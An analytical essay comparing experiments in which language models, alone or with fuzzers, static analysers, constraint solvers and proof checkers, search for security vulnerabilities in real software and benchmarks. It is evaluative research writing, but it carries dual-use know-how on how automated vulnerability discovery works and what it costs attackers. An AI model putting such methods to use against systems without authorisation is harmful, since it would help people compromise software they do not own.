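Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* explains that AISLE isolated the vulnerable code and showed it to small, cheap models. For the FreeBSD flaw, AISLE gave each model one function, explained what the function did and which data came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. The models had no tools and made one attempt each. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

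The OpenBSD flaw requires subtler reasoning about what happens when numbers exceed their maximum, and AISLE's prompt included a hint about this. One of the eight models identified the whole flaw, and another identified only part of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, but it described the OpenBSD code as robust.

AISLE also tested more than 25 models on a harmless snippet that looks like a classic database vulnerability but discards the user's input. Most of them, including some of the largest, wrongly classified the snippet as vulnerable, while a few small ones classified it correctly. AISLE first ran the test in May 2025, and newer Claude models have since passed it.

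After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when shown the fixed code. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

That error rate would make a search almost useless. A model that wrongly flagged two-thirds of the functions without known flaws would raise more than 36,000 false alarms in the projects that Lipp and colleagues studied. The real number would probably be lower, because AISLE measured the rate on fixed code, which is unusually hard to classify because it closely resembles the vulnerable version. AISLE did not measure the rate on ordinary functions.

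### The reply

Fort concluded that the advantage in this field lies in the system around the model. Critics objected that AISLE had removed the hardest part of the search by giving the models the right code with context. Fort concedes much of this in the caveats, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But Fort argues that a well-designed system routinely supplies such narrowed context. Anthropic's system did so too, by having Claude rank each file from 1 to 5 and starting with the most promising.

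Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection by giving models either the whole file or just the vulnerable function. Semgrep sells a static analyser, so it has its own commercial interest in the question. The table combines eight runs each by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A run counts as a success if the model's main finding was in the right function and explained at least part of how the flaw worked.

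| Flaw | Successes with the whole file | Successes with the function alone |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Gemini accounted for every failure in the right-hand column. Semgrep's headline claim is that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", but its own figures are less negative than that. Narrowing the view from a file to a function made a very large difference, and even the whole file is a tiny part of an operating system.

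Some of that gap can close without program analysis. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a workflow in which the model splits a file into chunks and a separate agent examines each one. With this workflow, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it every time. The two companies' prompts also differed, so chunking may not fully explain the improvement. Vidoc, another security vendor, does not report how many false alarms the workflow produced.

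David and Gervais had less success giving models the right file. They tested three models with read-only tools on six flaws linked to Mythos, and got six correct findings in 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 made five of them. The paper credits the sixth to Claude Opus 4.7, although the model identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Early in an attempt, the models usually settled on another plausible problem in the same file.

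### Scanning everything

AISLE's next approach skipped the narrowing. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, then has models review the resulting reports using text search. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. They correctly ignored the fixed version in 17 of 18, a much better record on fixed code than in the first experiment.

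AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in 10 hours. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review. AISLE closely examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked reports and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees. AISLE still had to narrow the search, but it did so after the scanner had read the code, by ranking reports instead of files.

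In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar found that step harder than AISLE's account suggests. clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two freely downloadable models, and neither run reported the known flaw. One of the models caught it in all 17 repeat scans of the file containing the flaw, so its first miss was bad luck. But that model's original run had labeled 30 findings as valid, and only one was a real defect. Adding a check for whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 findings to five.

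Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE has since found more than 200 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, including three in FreeBSD after the flaw Anthropic showcased had been patched. In August 2026, the founder of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were finding no more vulnerabilities in it. Fort writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE found six more within days.

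These are real flaws in complete, heavily examined projects, so the criticism of the first experiment doesn't apply to them. They are good evidence that AISLE's system works, but they don't show how much the system contributed, since AISLE hasn't published a comparison in which the same models searched the same projects without it. The totals also depend on how much time and money each company spent looking.

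### What happens when the location is withheld

A search succeeds only if the model reaches the right code and recognises the flaw there. If a model has a 10% chance of reaching the right function and a two-thirds chance of recognising the flaw once there, it will succeed about 7% of the time. A perfect narrowing tool could raise that to at most two-thirds. AISLE's first experiment measured only recognition, whereas a test that withholds the location measures both steps together. In practice, a tool returns a shortlist, so the model must also reject the harmless code on it.

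Priyanshu and colleagues withheld the vulnerability's location, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.229. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model found a correct file. When given the patched projects, GPT-5.5 still reported a vulnerable file 72% of the time. Antares-3B, a small model that the team's employer, Cisco, had trained for this task, scored 0.223 but reported a file in 97% of patched projects. Some of those reports may describe other real flaws, which the benchmark can't check.

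*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of narrowing. It ran the same agents on 35 projects with and without a ranked shortlist of functions. Each project had a known flaw in access control or in the protection of private information. A keyword filter and a language model produced the shortlist, which was about 30 times shorter than the full set of functions and still contained every vulnerable one.

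| Agent | Flaws found at least once in three runs, without and with the shortlist | Successes in 105 attempts, without and with | Average false positives, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 and 13 | 7 and 19 | 410 and 1,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 and 9 | 12 and 11 | 240 and 598 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Not given |

The shortlist seems to have helped Opus 4.7 a great deal, but the baseline without it may be too low. In 28 of the projects, at least one run without the shortlist produced no false positives, which suggests that a run may have failed. With the shortlist, Opus 4.8 succeeded on more distinct flaws but had no more successes in total, and it produced more than twice as many false positives.

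The full Antaeus system found 20 of the 35 flaws with either Claude model. It examined every function on the shortlist and gave the model related code and a summary of the project's security. With Opus 4.7, removing the related code cut the total to 13, and removing the summary cut it to 11. A shortlist therefore seems to be much more useful when the model has to examine every entry and has enough context to judge each one.

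### How much context to add

Other experiments had mixed results on whether more context helps. *ChainVul* (2026) found that supplying the code behind a flaw's root cause raised F1 by 7.5% to 13.0% over supplying only the code that the patch touched. In *Representation Matters* (2026), models were right 53.5% of the time with raw source code, 74.4% with a graph of the program and 69.4% with both, so adding the source code to the graph may have distracted them.

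*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found that adding code from other functions did not consistently improve detection and sometimes made it worse. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 54.0%. But the published scores for the best models match what a test containing only vulnerable code would produce. On such a test, a model that called everything vulnerable would score 100%, and a model that became more cautious about calling code vulnerable would score lower.

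Letting the model choose what code to see may work better than choosing for it in advance. On ordinary software defects, *APG* (2026) compared a code graph that the model could query with one supplied in bulk. Queries cut the average input from 45,800 tokens to 4,200 and raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026) used a more demanding baseline by adding a map of the project to commercial coding agents that already had all their usual tools. With the map, their answers about the project's structure were 12.2% more accurate on average and took 53.9% less time. Neither experiment involved security flaws, but savings of this size would let an agent with a fixed budget examine more code.

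None of these experiments compared how well one of today's strongest models finds a hidden security flaw with an ordinary command line alone and with slices and graph queries added. Priyanshu and colleagues' benchmark could support that comparison, but its agents had only 15 commands per task, and running out of them accounted for about a third of all failures. With so few commands, a tool that reduces the number needed could produce a large gain that would shrink or vanish for an attacker who can run thousands.

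## Stating the rule that the code should obey

Finding the right function helps only someone who can tell what the function is supposed to do. In the voucher example, the subtraction is a flaw because a shop shouldn't pay customers to take its goods, and that rule appears nowhere in the code. An analyser finds only what its rules describe, so someone has to write the rule before the analyser can find the flaw.

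For taint analysis, the rules are mostly lists of sources, sinks and the checks that make data safe. They also specify, for library functions whose code the tool can't analyze, whether data that goes in comes out again. Small gaps in these lists compound. Suppose a flaw depends on one source, one sink and one library function in between, and each of those lists is 80% complete. If the gaps are unrelated, the tool will have all three entries only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

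Engineers have traditionally written these lists by hand, often one programming framework at a time. A language model can instead propose entries from function names, comments and documentation. The analyser then traces the data, which it can do across thousands of functions with the same results on every run.

### Sources and sinks

Li, Dutta and Naik tested this division of labour in *IRIS* (ICLR 2025). GPT-4 labelled library functions as sources or sinks, the static analyser CodeQL traced the paths between them, and GPT-4 then reviewed those paths. Of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, CodeQL found 27 with its own rules and IRIS found 55. The average share of false reports fell only slightly, from about 90% to 85%.

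GPT-4's review could only remove reports, so the extra finds must have come from the better lists. CodeQL could already trace many of these flaws once it had the right entries. However, the comparison measures what a model adds to an analyser, and a capability evaluation has to measure the reverse. GPT-4 is also several generations behind today's models.

Lin (2025), in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis*, describes a similar system, AdaTaint. A model proposes sources and sinks, and a trained classifier filters the resulting alerts. Lin tested it on Juliet and SV-COMP, two large collections of test programs, and compared it with a simple custom-built analyser.

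| Configuration | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser alone | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| Analyser with the model's sources and sinks | 76.2% | 68.4% |
| Analyser with the filter | 67.5% | 82.9% |
| Full AdaTaint | 75.4% | 84.3% |

The model's lists raised recall by 4.9 percentage points without the filter and by 7.9 with it, far less than the doubling in IRIS. A possible reason is that artificial test programs rely mostly on standard functions that an analyser already covers. Most of the improvement in precision came from the filter.

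These figures are weak evidence. The abstract reports an 11.2% gain in recall over CodeQL, another analyser called Joern, and systems that use only a model. The results table has no row for any of the three, and it shows AdaTaint's recall only about 6% above that of the analyser alone.

Better lists don't help when the analyser fails at the tracing itself. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) compares FlowDroid, a widely used analyser for Android apps, with models that traced the data themselves. The models could browse an app's decompiled code and follow references from one function to another, but they had no taint analyser.

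On DroidBench, a public set of 190 test cases, FlowDroid found 42% of the data leaks with a precision of 83%. Gemini 3 Flash found 95% with a precision of 96%. Qwen3.5-27B, which is small enough to run on local hardware, found 89% with a precision of 87%. FlowDroid's standard lists are sufficient for DroidBench, so its low recall isn't due to entries missing from those lists. FlowDroid scored zero on implicit flows, where private data affects only which branch the program takes, as with the voucher number in the toy example. Gemini's F1 on those flows was 0.94.

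The models may have seen DroidBench in training, but Miazzo and colleagues also examined five real apps. This time they gave FlowDroid every source and sink that Gemini had named. Gemini still reported 17 leaks that FlowDroid missed, and two human reviewers confirmed 16 of them. FlowDroid also found several leaks that Gemini missed, which is a reason to try combining the two. The paper leaves that for future work.

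### Testing a rule that a model has inferred

A rule that a model infers is a guess about what the programmers intended, and running the code is one way to test it. In property-based testing, an engineer states a property that should hold for every valid input, and a framework generates inputs to search for a counterexample. For a compression library, the property might be that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

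In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent take the engineer's role in testing 100 popular Python packages. The agent inferred properties from the code and documentation, wrote and ran tests, and reconsidered any failures. The researchers judged 56% of the bug reports they reviewed to be valid, and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on a ranking rubric, 86% were valid.

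A failed test can mean that the code is wrong or that the agent misunderstood it, and telling the two apart takes work. Before filing reports from this project, Anthropic sent the highest-priority candidates to three experts, whose review averaged an hour per bug. It dropped any candidate an expert was unsure about, then checked the rest again. An attacker could be less careful, since a false lead would waste time but not annoy a maintainer.

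Even the right property doesn't guarantee a find, since random inputs to the voucher function would almost never include 333,332.

A formal proof avoids that problem by covering every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort. They still cover only the properties someone has stated. For example, a proof that the voucher function never writes outside its own memory would not stop the function from returning a price of minus 5.

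Most agents test only the code they suspect is flawed. If an agent wrongly judges a function safe, it moves on without running the code that would have revealed the mistake. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built to catch these mistakes. Whenever the model judges code safe, it must write down the assumption behind that judgment as an assertion, a line in the program that raises an alarm if the assumption is false. A fuzzer then looks for inputs that set off the alarms. Each alarm reveals either a flaw in the program or a mistake in the model's understanding, which the model then corrects.

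The assertions can also make bugs easier to find with the fuzzer. In the paper's main example, a program stores two counts that should always agree, and an unusual input can make them differ. The program doesn't crash at that point, and the memory error occurs later, in another part of the program, only if several narrow conditions hold. With an assertion that the counts agree, the fuzzer can catch the problem at the earlier point.

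Luo and colleagues tested Code-Augur with two frontier models on two benchmarks, one drawn from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the other from a database of open-source vulnerabilities. Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than the comparison systems, ATLANTIS and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The comparison with Claude Code is especially useful because that agent can run commands.

The paper credits the inferred rules with a central role in finding vulnerabilities. But Code-Augur also analyzes a program component by component and includes a fuzzer, so the main reported gain is for the whole system. Outside the benchmarks, Code-Augur found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers have fixed or confirmed.

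### Rules about who may do what

Broken access control lets one user of a web application read or change another user's data. It is hard to specify for an analyser because a proper check can take many forms. One application compares the user with a record's owner, another queries the database only for that user's records, and a third does the check in a separate file before the request arrives at the code that handles it.

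*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the general rule that a program must have established that a user may perform an operation on a stored object before it reads or changes that object at the user's request. To make the rule specific to each entry point, the model lists the objects a request can select, the operations on them, and the lines of code that restrict who may perform those operations.

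Their system, FLINT, accepts the listed objects and operations as given, but accepts a check only after a symbolic verifier has confirmed it in the code. The verifier traces where the values in the check come from and determines whether the check protects every path to the operation. Yang and colleagues chose this arrangement because code that merely looks like a check can fool a model. In one of their examples, the model cited a permission check as protecting an operation, but the check approved every user.

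The team tested FLINT on 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. It flagged an average of 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model without the verifier flagged 46.7%. FLINT treats an operation as unprotected until it can verify a check, so some of this gain could have come from flagging more code. But counting only its most confident findings, FLINT still had higher recall and fewer false alarms than the model alone, and it better distinguished vulnerable versions from fixed ones. Yang and colleagues also gave the verifier 2,926 fabricated claims, and none led it to clear an operation that the researchers knew to be unprotected.

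This is some of the better evidence that an analysis tool can add to what a model does, because both sides of the comparison use the same model. The comparison doesn't show how much FLINT would help an agent that could also run the application and send it requests. The researchers also used FLINT to find 112 previously unknown flaws in popular open-source applications and have reported all of them to the developers.

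### Anthropic's logic-bug experiment

FLINT starts with a general rule that people wrote. No such general rule exists for many logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule of its own that may be unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares four ways of using a model to look for these bugs.

In agentic code review, the model explores the source code and looks for mistakes. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the code is correct, and any step that fails points to a possible bug. In the other two methods, the model works with a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine.

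*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news report on the experiment, describes a benchmark of 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unpatched source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A run succeeded if one of those inputs made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. Anthropic ran each method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded.

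In the blind trials, the model had to work out the invariant for itself. In the informed trials, the researchers supplied it.

| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 by reading, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

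For these bugs, giving the model the rule clearly helped more than giving it a tool. The rule nearly doubled the code review score and more than doubled the proof score. Neither tool-based method approached those scores, even with the rule. In the informed symbolic execution trial, the model made most of its 13 finds by reading the code, and the engine could confirm only two of the 13.

The difference between review and fuzzing is too large to be luck. If each of the 11 bugs that only one method found had been equally likely to be found by either, the chance of review finding all 11 would be 1 in 2,048. That calculation assumes the bugs are independent, which may overstate the evidence because 17 of the 21 came from two projects. The difference between 11 and 8 is much less informative.

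Anthropic assumed that a model that produced a successful input had reasoned correctly about the broken rule. A model could also find such an input by chance, but this was probably rare, since model-assisted fuzzing found nothing in the blind trials when allowed the same number of inputs.

The informed scores of 20 and 21 are best read as what the model can do once someone else has solved much of the problem. A large program should obey many rules, and the researchers gave the model the one they knew the program broke. That probably also told the model roughly where to look, much as AISLE's prompts did by presenting the vulnerable function with an explanation. An attacker who wrote down a thousand correct rules for SQLite would still have to find out which of them SQLite breaks.

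The experiment also compared reading with tool-based methods, not with reading plus tools. A reviewer who could call a fuzzer when it seemed useful might do better than either method alone. The limit of 1,000 submitted inputs may also have put fuzzing at a disadvantage, because fuzzing depends on trying huge numbers of inputs. A fuzzer can run any number of inputs before submitting, but without a crash or a known rule it has no good way to choose which 1,000 to submit.

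Newer models did much better at the blind version of code review. Anthropic tested nine models, and Pogorelec gives the scores of Mythos 5 and three others.

| Model | Bugs found by blind code review |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 21 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 of 21 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 of 21 |

Mythos 5.2 closed almost half of the gap between what Mythos 5 found alone and what it found when given the rule. If this trend continues, systems that help a model state the rules may add less with each generation of models. This is another reason not to assume that the results of IRIS, which used GPT-4, apply to current models.

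Some of the improvement could come from memory, because all 21 bugs were public and newer models may have seen more of the fixes in training. Anthropic checked for this by asking each model about the 21 bugs without showing it the source code. That check would catch a model that can recite a bug's details, but it might miss one that recognises the bug only when it sees the code.

Memory is less likely to explain the differences between methods, since the same model used all four. It also can't explain the previously undisclosed bugs that Anthropic found in separate tests of macOS, the Rust compiler, the chip-security project Caliptra, and the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them. Faisal (2026) writes in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that the benchmark runs turned up 316 other bugs, 189 of them already fixed or known. If so, the scores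 out of 21 leave out most of what the model found.

### Why memory errors may be different

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes bugs that break rules every program should follow, such as those on memory safety, from bugs that break rules specific to one program, such as that every voter can vote only once. Anthropic's benchmark is about the second kind, where stating the rule is the hard part.

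For memory errors, the sanitizer already checks the rule, so a fuzzer can test millions of inputs without anyone specifying what the code should do. Telling the model that programs shouldn't read freed memory would add nothing. The hard part is reaching the faulty state, and a fuzzer or a solver may help with that far more than it did with the 21 logic bugs.

The choice of projects also matters, because a fuzzer that looks for crashes would have had little to find in either SQLite or image-png, however well the model used it. Developers have fuzzed SQLite heavily for years, so the remaining bugs are disproportionately ones that fuzzers miss. The image-png library is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors.

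Rules specific to one program can still help with memory errors. In Code-Augur's example, the sanitizer already checked the rule that the program eventually broke, but the assertion about the two counts made the flaw easier to reach. A model that infers such rules might gain more from a fuzzer on memory errors than Mythos 5 did on logic bugs, because each rule gives the fuzzer a nearer target and the sanitizer can confirm the result.

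## Solving for whether a path through the program can occur

Once someone has a rule and a suspicious piece of code, they need to find out whether any input can make the program break the rule there. A constraint solver can often answer this exactly, but someone must first turn the path through the program to that code into a list of conditions.

### Path conditions and the solver's three answers

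A symbolic execution engine keeps two records as it steps through the code. The first gives the value of every variable as a formula over the unknown inputs, and is updated by each assignment. The second, called the path condition, lists the conditions the inputs must meet for the program to reach the current point. Each branch adds a condition to this list.

The voucher function has two paths, one ending in a price of minus 5 and the other in a price of 20. To test the rule that prices can't be negative, the engine adds "the price is below zero" to each path condition and sends both to the solver.

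If the answer is "satisfiable", some input meets every condition on the list, and the solver returns an example. For the path that ends at minus 5, the example is 333,332. "Unsatisfiable" means no input meets all the conditions. The other path gets this answer because 20 is not below zero, so the program can't break the rule along that path, though it might along another. "Unknown" means the solver stopped, often at a time limit, before finding an answer.

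An engineer learns nothing about the program when the solver returns "unknown". Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, complains that it is very easy to write something that keeps an SMT solver running for hours, with no sign of whether it will finish. Regular users develop a feel for which problems the solver can handle, and write their code to suit it.

The other two answers are only as reliable as the translation into conditions. Suppose the shop rewrote its function in C, with 32-bit numbers, and changed the condition to `3 * v + 7 == 1000004`. In ordinary arithmetic, no whole number satisfies this. But 32-bit numbers start again from zero after 4,294,967,295, so the voucher number 2,863,644,863 satisfies it. An engine that used ordinary arithmetic would wrongly report that the path is impossible. Solvers can avoid this mistake by treating each number as a fixed-length row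 of bits.

### Why large programs defeat the method

Each extra branch can double the number of paths. The solver can discard the impossible ones, but in a large program far too many usually remain to explore. Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, describe two further obstacles. The engine can't follow calls into the operating system or a complex library unless someone has written a model of them, and it has no method for choosing where to start in a large project.

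Engineers deal with these problems by writing a small test program for the engine. It starts at a function near the suspicious code, declares which data is unknown, and replaces irrelevant parts of the project with stand-ins. Suppose a suspicious function has 10 independent branches and the program must pass through 50 others to reach it. Starting from the beginning of the program gives 2⁶⁰ paths, more than a billion billion, while starting at the function gives 1,024.

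The drawback is that whoever writes the test program has to guess what state the first 50 branches would have left behind. The engine reports flaws that can't happen if the guess allows states the real program never reaches, and it can miss flaws if the guess leaves out real states. Guessing correctly takes thorough knowledge of both the project and the engine, and Shafiuzzaman and colleagues consider this manual work the main obstacle to using symbolic execution on a large scale.

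### A model that writes the test programs

In the SAILOR system, a language model does this work. The static analyser CodeQL first lists suspicious places in the project. For each one, the model reads the surrounding code, writes a test program, and revises it whenever the compiler or the engine reports a problem. The engine then searches for an input that breaks the rule. Finally, SAILOR replays that input on the project's unmodified code, using a sanitizer to check for memory errors. The rules mostly come from templates for common types of memory flaw, so the model seldom has to work one out.

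SAILOR found 379 previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in 10 C and C++ projects totalling 6.8 million lines of code. The best of five baselines, Claude Code with access to the whole codebase and no limit on interaction, found 12. Without the static analyser to pick targets, SAILOR's total fell by a factor of 12.2. SAILOR confirmed no vulnerabilities when the model couldn't revise its test programs.

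This gain is far larger than in any comparison described so far, and the baseline, an agent free to explore the code, is the right kind for a capability evaluation. But the two systems differed in more than the symbolic engine. SAILOR works through a long list of targets one by one. In GNU Binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, CodeQL produced 19,140 findings, which filters reduced to 1,260 targets. The model had up to 60 turns on each target, or up to 75,600 in total. An agent with a single general task may stop long before that, even without a limit. Antaeus, the shortlist system from the section on narrowing, also did much better when the model had to examine every entry.

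Shafiuzzaman and colleagues also state that no approach without symbolic execution found more than 12 vulnerabilities. That figure is the best baseline's total, so it doesn't show how many another way of checking would have found with the same long list and number of turns.

An attacker may not be able to reach all 379 either. SAILOR starts at a function inside the project, with data that the test program built. A crash there is dangerous only if outside input can put the complete program in the same state.

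### The maze experiment

In *Wake 5*, Gattermayer and Převrátil (2026) studied the same step on much simpler code, comparing three fuzzers with an agent that used a constraint solver. The targets were smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money directly. The researchers' company, ack3, makes one of the fuzzers, Wake.

The contracts are five artificial mazes. Each stores a position on a 7-by-7 grid, and every move takes eight 64-bit numbers as input. Some cells contain an assertion that fails only if those numbers meet a chain of arithmetic conditions, and the score is the number of different assertions a tool makes fail. The researchers used the Z3 solver to determine that exactly 153 assertions were reachable, and confirmed each by running the contract on the solver's solution.

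| Approach | Time | Assertions reached, out of 153 |
|---|---|---|
| Wake's fuzzer | 8 hours per maze | 75 (median of five rounds) |
| Foundry | 8 hours per maze | 71 (median of five rounds) |
| Echidna | 8 hours per maze | 70 (median of five rounds) |
| All three fuzzers, all rounds together | 600 hours on one processor core | 93 |
| Test program written by the agent | 33 to 79 minutes for all five mazes | 153 in each of five runs |

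The fuzzers made most of their finds early. Wake reached a median of 68 assertions after one hour and only 75 after eight. Speed also made little difference. Foundry ran about 30,000 transactions per second and Echidna 2,600, yet they finished one assertion apart.

The reason is that a fuzzer's random choices rarely match the constants in the mazes' conditions. Wake's fuzzer favours small numbers, so by the paper's figures 51% of its choices fall below 2³², compared with about two in ten billion for a fuzzer that chose evenly from all 64-bit numbers. This helps a great deal because the constants are all below 2³², but each choice still has only a 6.9 × 10⁻¹² chance of matching a particular 32-bit constant. At Wake's speed of 29,931 transactions per second, a match would take about 56 days on average, even if every transaction tested the right condition. A fuzzer that chose evenly would need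 about 20 million years. If a cell required two such matches at once, Wake's chance per try would drop to about 5 × 10⁻²³.

Other conditions are much easier. One cell requires one number to be the square of another, which holds when both are zero or both are one. Wake generates zero and one so often that about one try in 800 meets this condition. The fuzzers therefore find the easy half of the assertions quickly and then find few others. Echidna and Foundry also reuse constants from the contract, but they stalled at nearly the same level.

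A solver calculates the number from the condition, so the size of the search space matters much less. The researchers gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the five mazes and Wake, and asked it to find the assertions. It wrote a program that read the conditions from the source code, planned a route to each cell, and used Z3 to work out the inputs. Wake then ran the contract on those inputs, and an assertion counted only if it failed when the contract actually ran. In the fifth run, for which the researchers kept the fullest records, 151 of the 153 finds came from Z3's solutions and two from random moves.

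Some of the delay came from problems for which Z3 returned "unknown." In the first run, the agent had 150 assertions after 37 minutes but did not get the last three until minute 79. Z3 could not settle those three in their original form, so the agent's program had to restate them in terms of individual bits.

The runs cost between $7.28 and $45.94 in model fees. Much of that paid for unnecessary work, because the agent had no rule for when to stop. In three runs, it kept working for one to three hours after its last find. The cheapest run probably gives the best estimate of what a fast solution costs, since the operator ended it at minute 33, when the agent had reached all 153.

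### What the mazes leave open

The mazes suit a solver almost perfectly because every condition is short arithmetic that the agent could read in the source code, and every rule is already written as an assertion. The researchers had also used Z3 to establish which assertions were reachable, so a perfect score with Z3 was possible.

The experiment doesn't separate the model's contribution from the solver's. Echidna's symbolic execution mode was off, and the researchers tested no other fuzzer that solves constraints. Such a fuzzer might have closed much of the gap without a language model. They also didn't test an agent without a solver, and Opus 4.8 might have solved many of the conditions with algebra or a short script. The result shows that a model and a solver together beat random search on this kind of code, but not how much the solver adds to the model, which a capability evaluation needs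 to measure.

The agent came up with the solver approach by itself, without an analysis harness built around Z3 or instructions to treat the mazes as equations. If a strong model can do this from a general brief, a test that gives it a command line and a solver it can call may already capture most of the benefit. A test in a sealed sandbox with no solver installed might miss that benefit, unless the model can write a good enough solver itself. The agent did have slightly more than a command line, including a separate reviewer and a second model, GPT-5.5, as a research helper. In the fifth run, every recorded call to the helper failed, and the agent still finished in 34 minutes.

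The agent may also have seen similar mazes in training, since the program that generates them is public. The constants were new, so it couldn't have memorised the answers, but it could have learned the approach.

On a real contract, the results were less clear-cut. In one audit, human testers using Wake found six critical flaws and one of medium severity in 17 person-days. Two agents, working separately on the same fuzzing task, reported these findings:

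| Agent run | Critical | High | Medium | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 1 | 84 hours |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 2 | 28 hours |

These are good results, but the two runs differed a lot, and the longer one found less.

On real code, the agent also has to supply the rule, and Gattermayer and Převrátil warn that it may copy the rule from the faulty code. If a contract mistakenly credits customers with twice what they deposit, an agent that reads the contract to learn the correct balance may double the deposit too, and the test will pass. A solver does not help with that mistake. In Anthropic's experiment on logic bugs, symbolic execution found nothing unless the researchers supplied the rule. The Wake 5 paper separately tested another kind of tool, static analysis, and found that it didn't help agents find more bugs.

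### Proofs that cover every path

Symbolic execution analyzes paths one at a time, but a formal proof can cover all of them together. Suppose the shop's program adds up the prices in a basket. An engine has to treat each basket size as a separate path, and there is no limit to the number of sizes. A proof can cover every size in two steps, by showing that the total is right for an empty basket and that, if it is right after any given number of items, it stays right after one more.

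The main difficulty with formal proof has always been the labour. Langley recalls that the team behind seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, took about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the code. But once the statement to be proved is right, the form of the proof hardly matters as long as a proof checker accepts it. This suits language models well, because a model can try any number of bad ideas and the checker will reject every proof that doesn't work.

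In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied this approach to the fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. They turned each test into a statement about every possible input up to a certain size, and Claude tried to prove it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries within a few weeks. The proofs show that the program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq, a proof checker, verified them.

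A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. People don't need to read them because Rocq checks every step.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. Some were buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, and others were logic errors. Trying to prove a statement is a good way to find bugs because a false statement has no proof, and the point where the attempt fails often shows why it is false. Langley describes the "galling experience" people have when they discover, after hours of work on a proof, that the statement is false.

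Claude did not prove every statement it attempted, and some targets needed code changes first. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with the statements that Claude could not prove.

### What the guarantees cover

A proof about one entry point doesn't cover the rest of the library. The 239 proofs also describe programs that run a single thread, contain all their library code in one file, and have a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET lists threads, libraries loaded at run time, and misbehaving hardware among the risks the proofs leave out.

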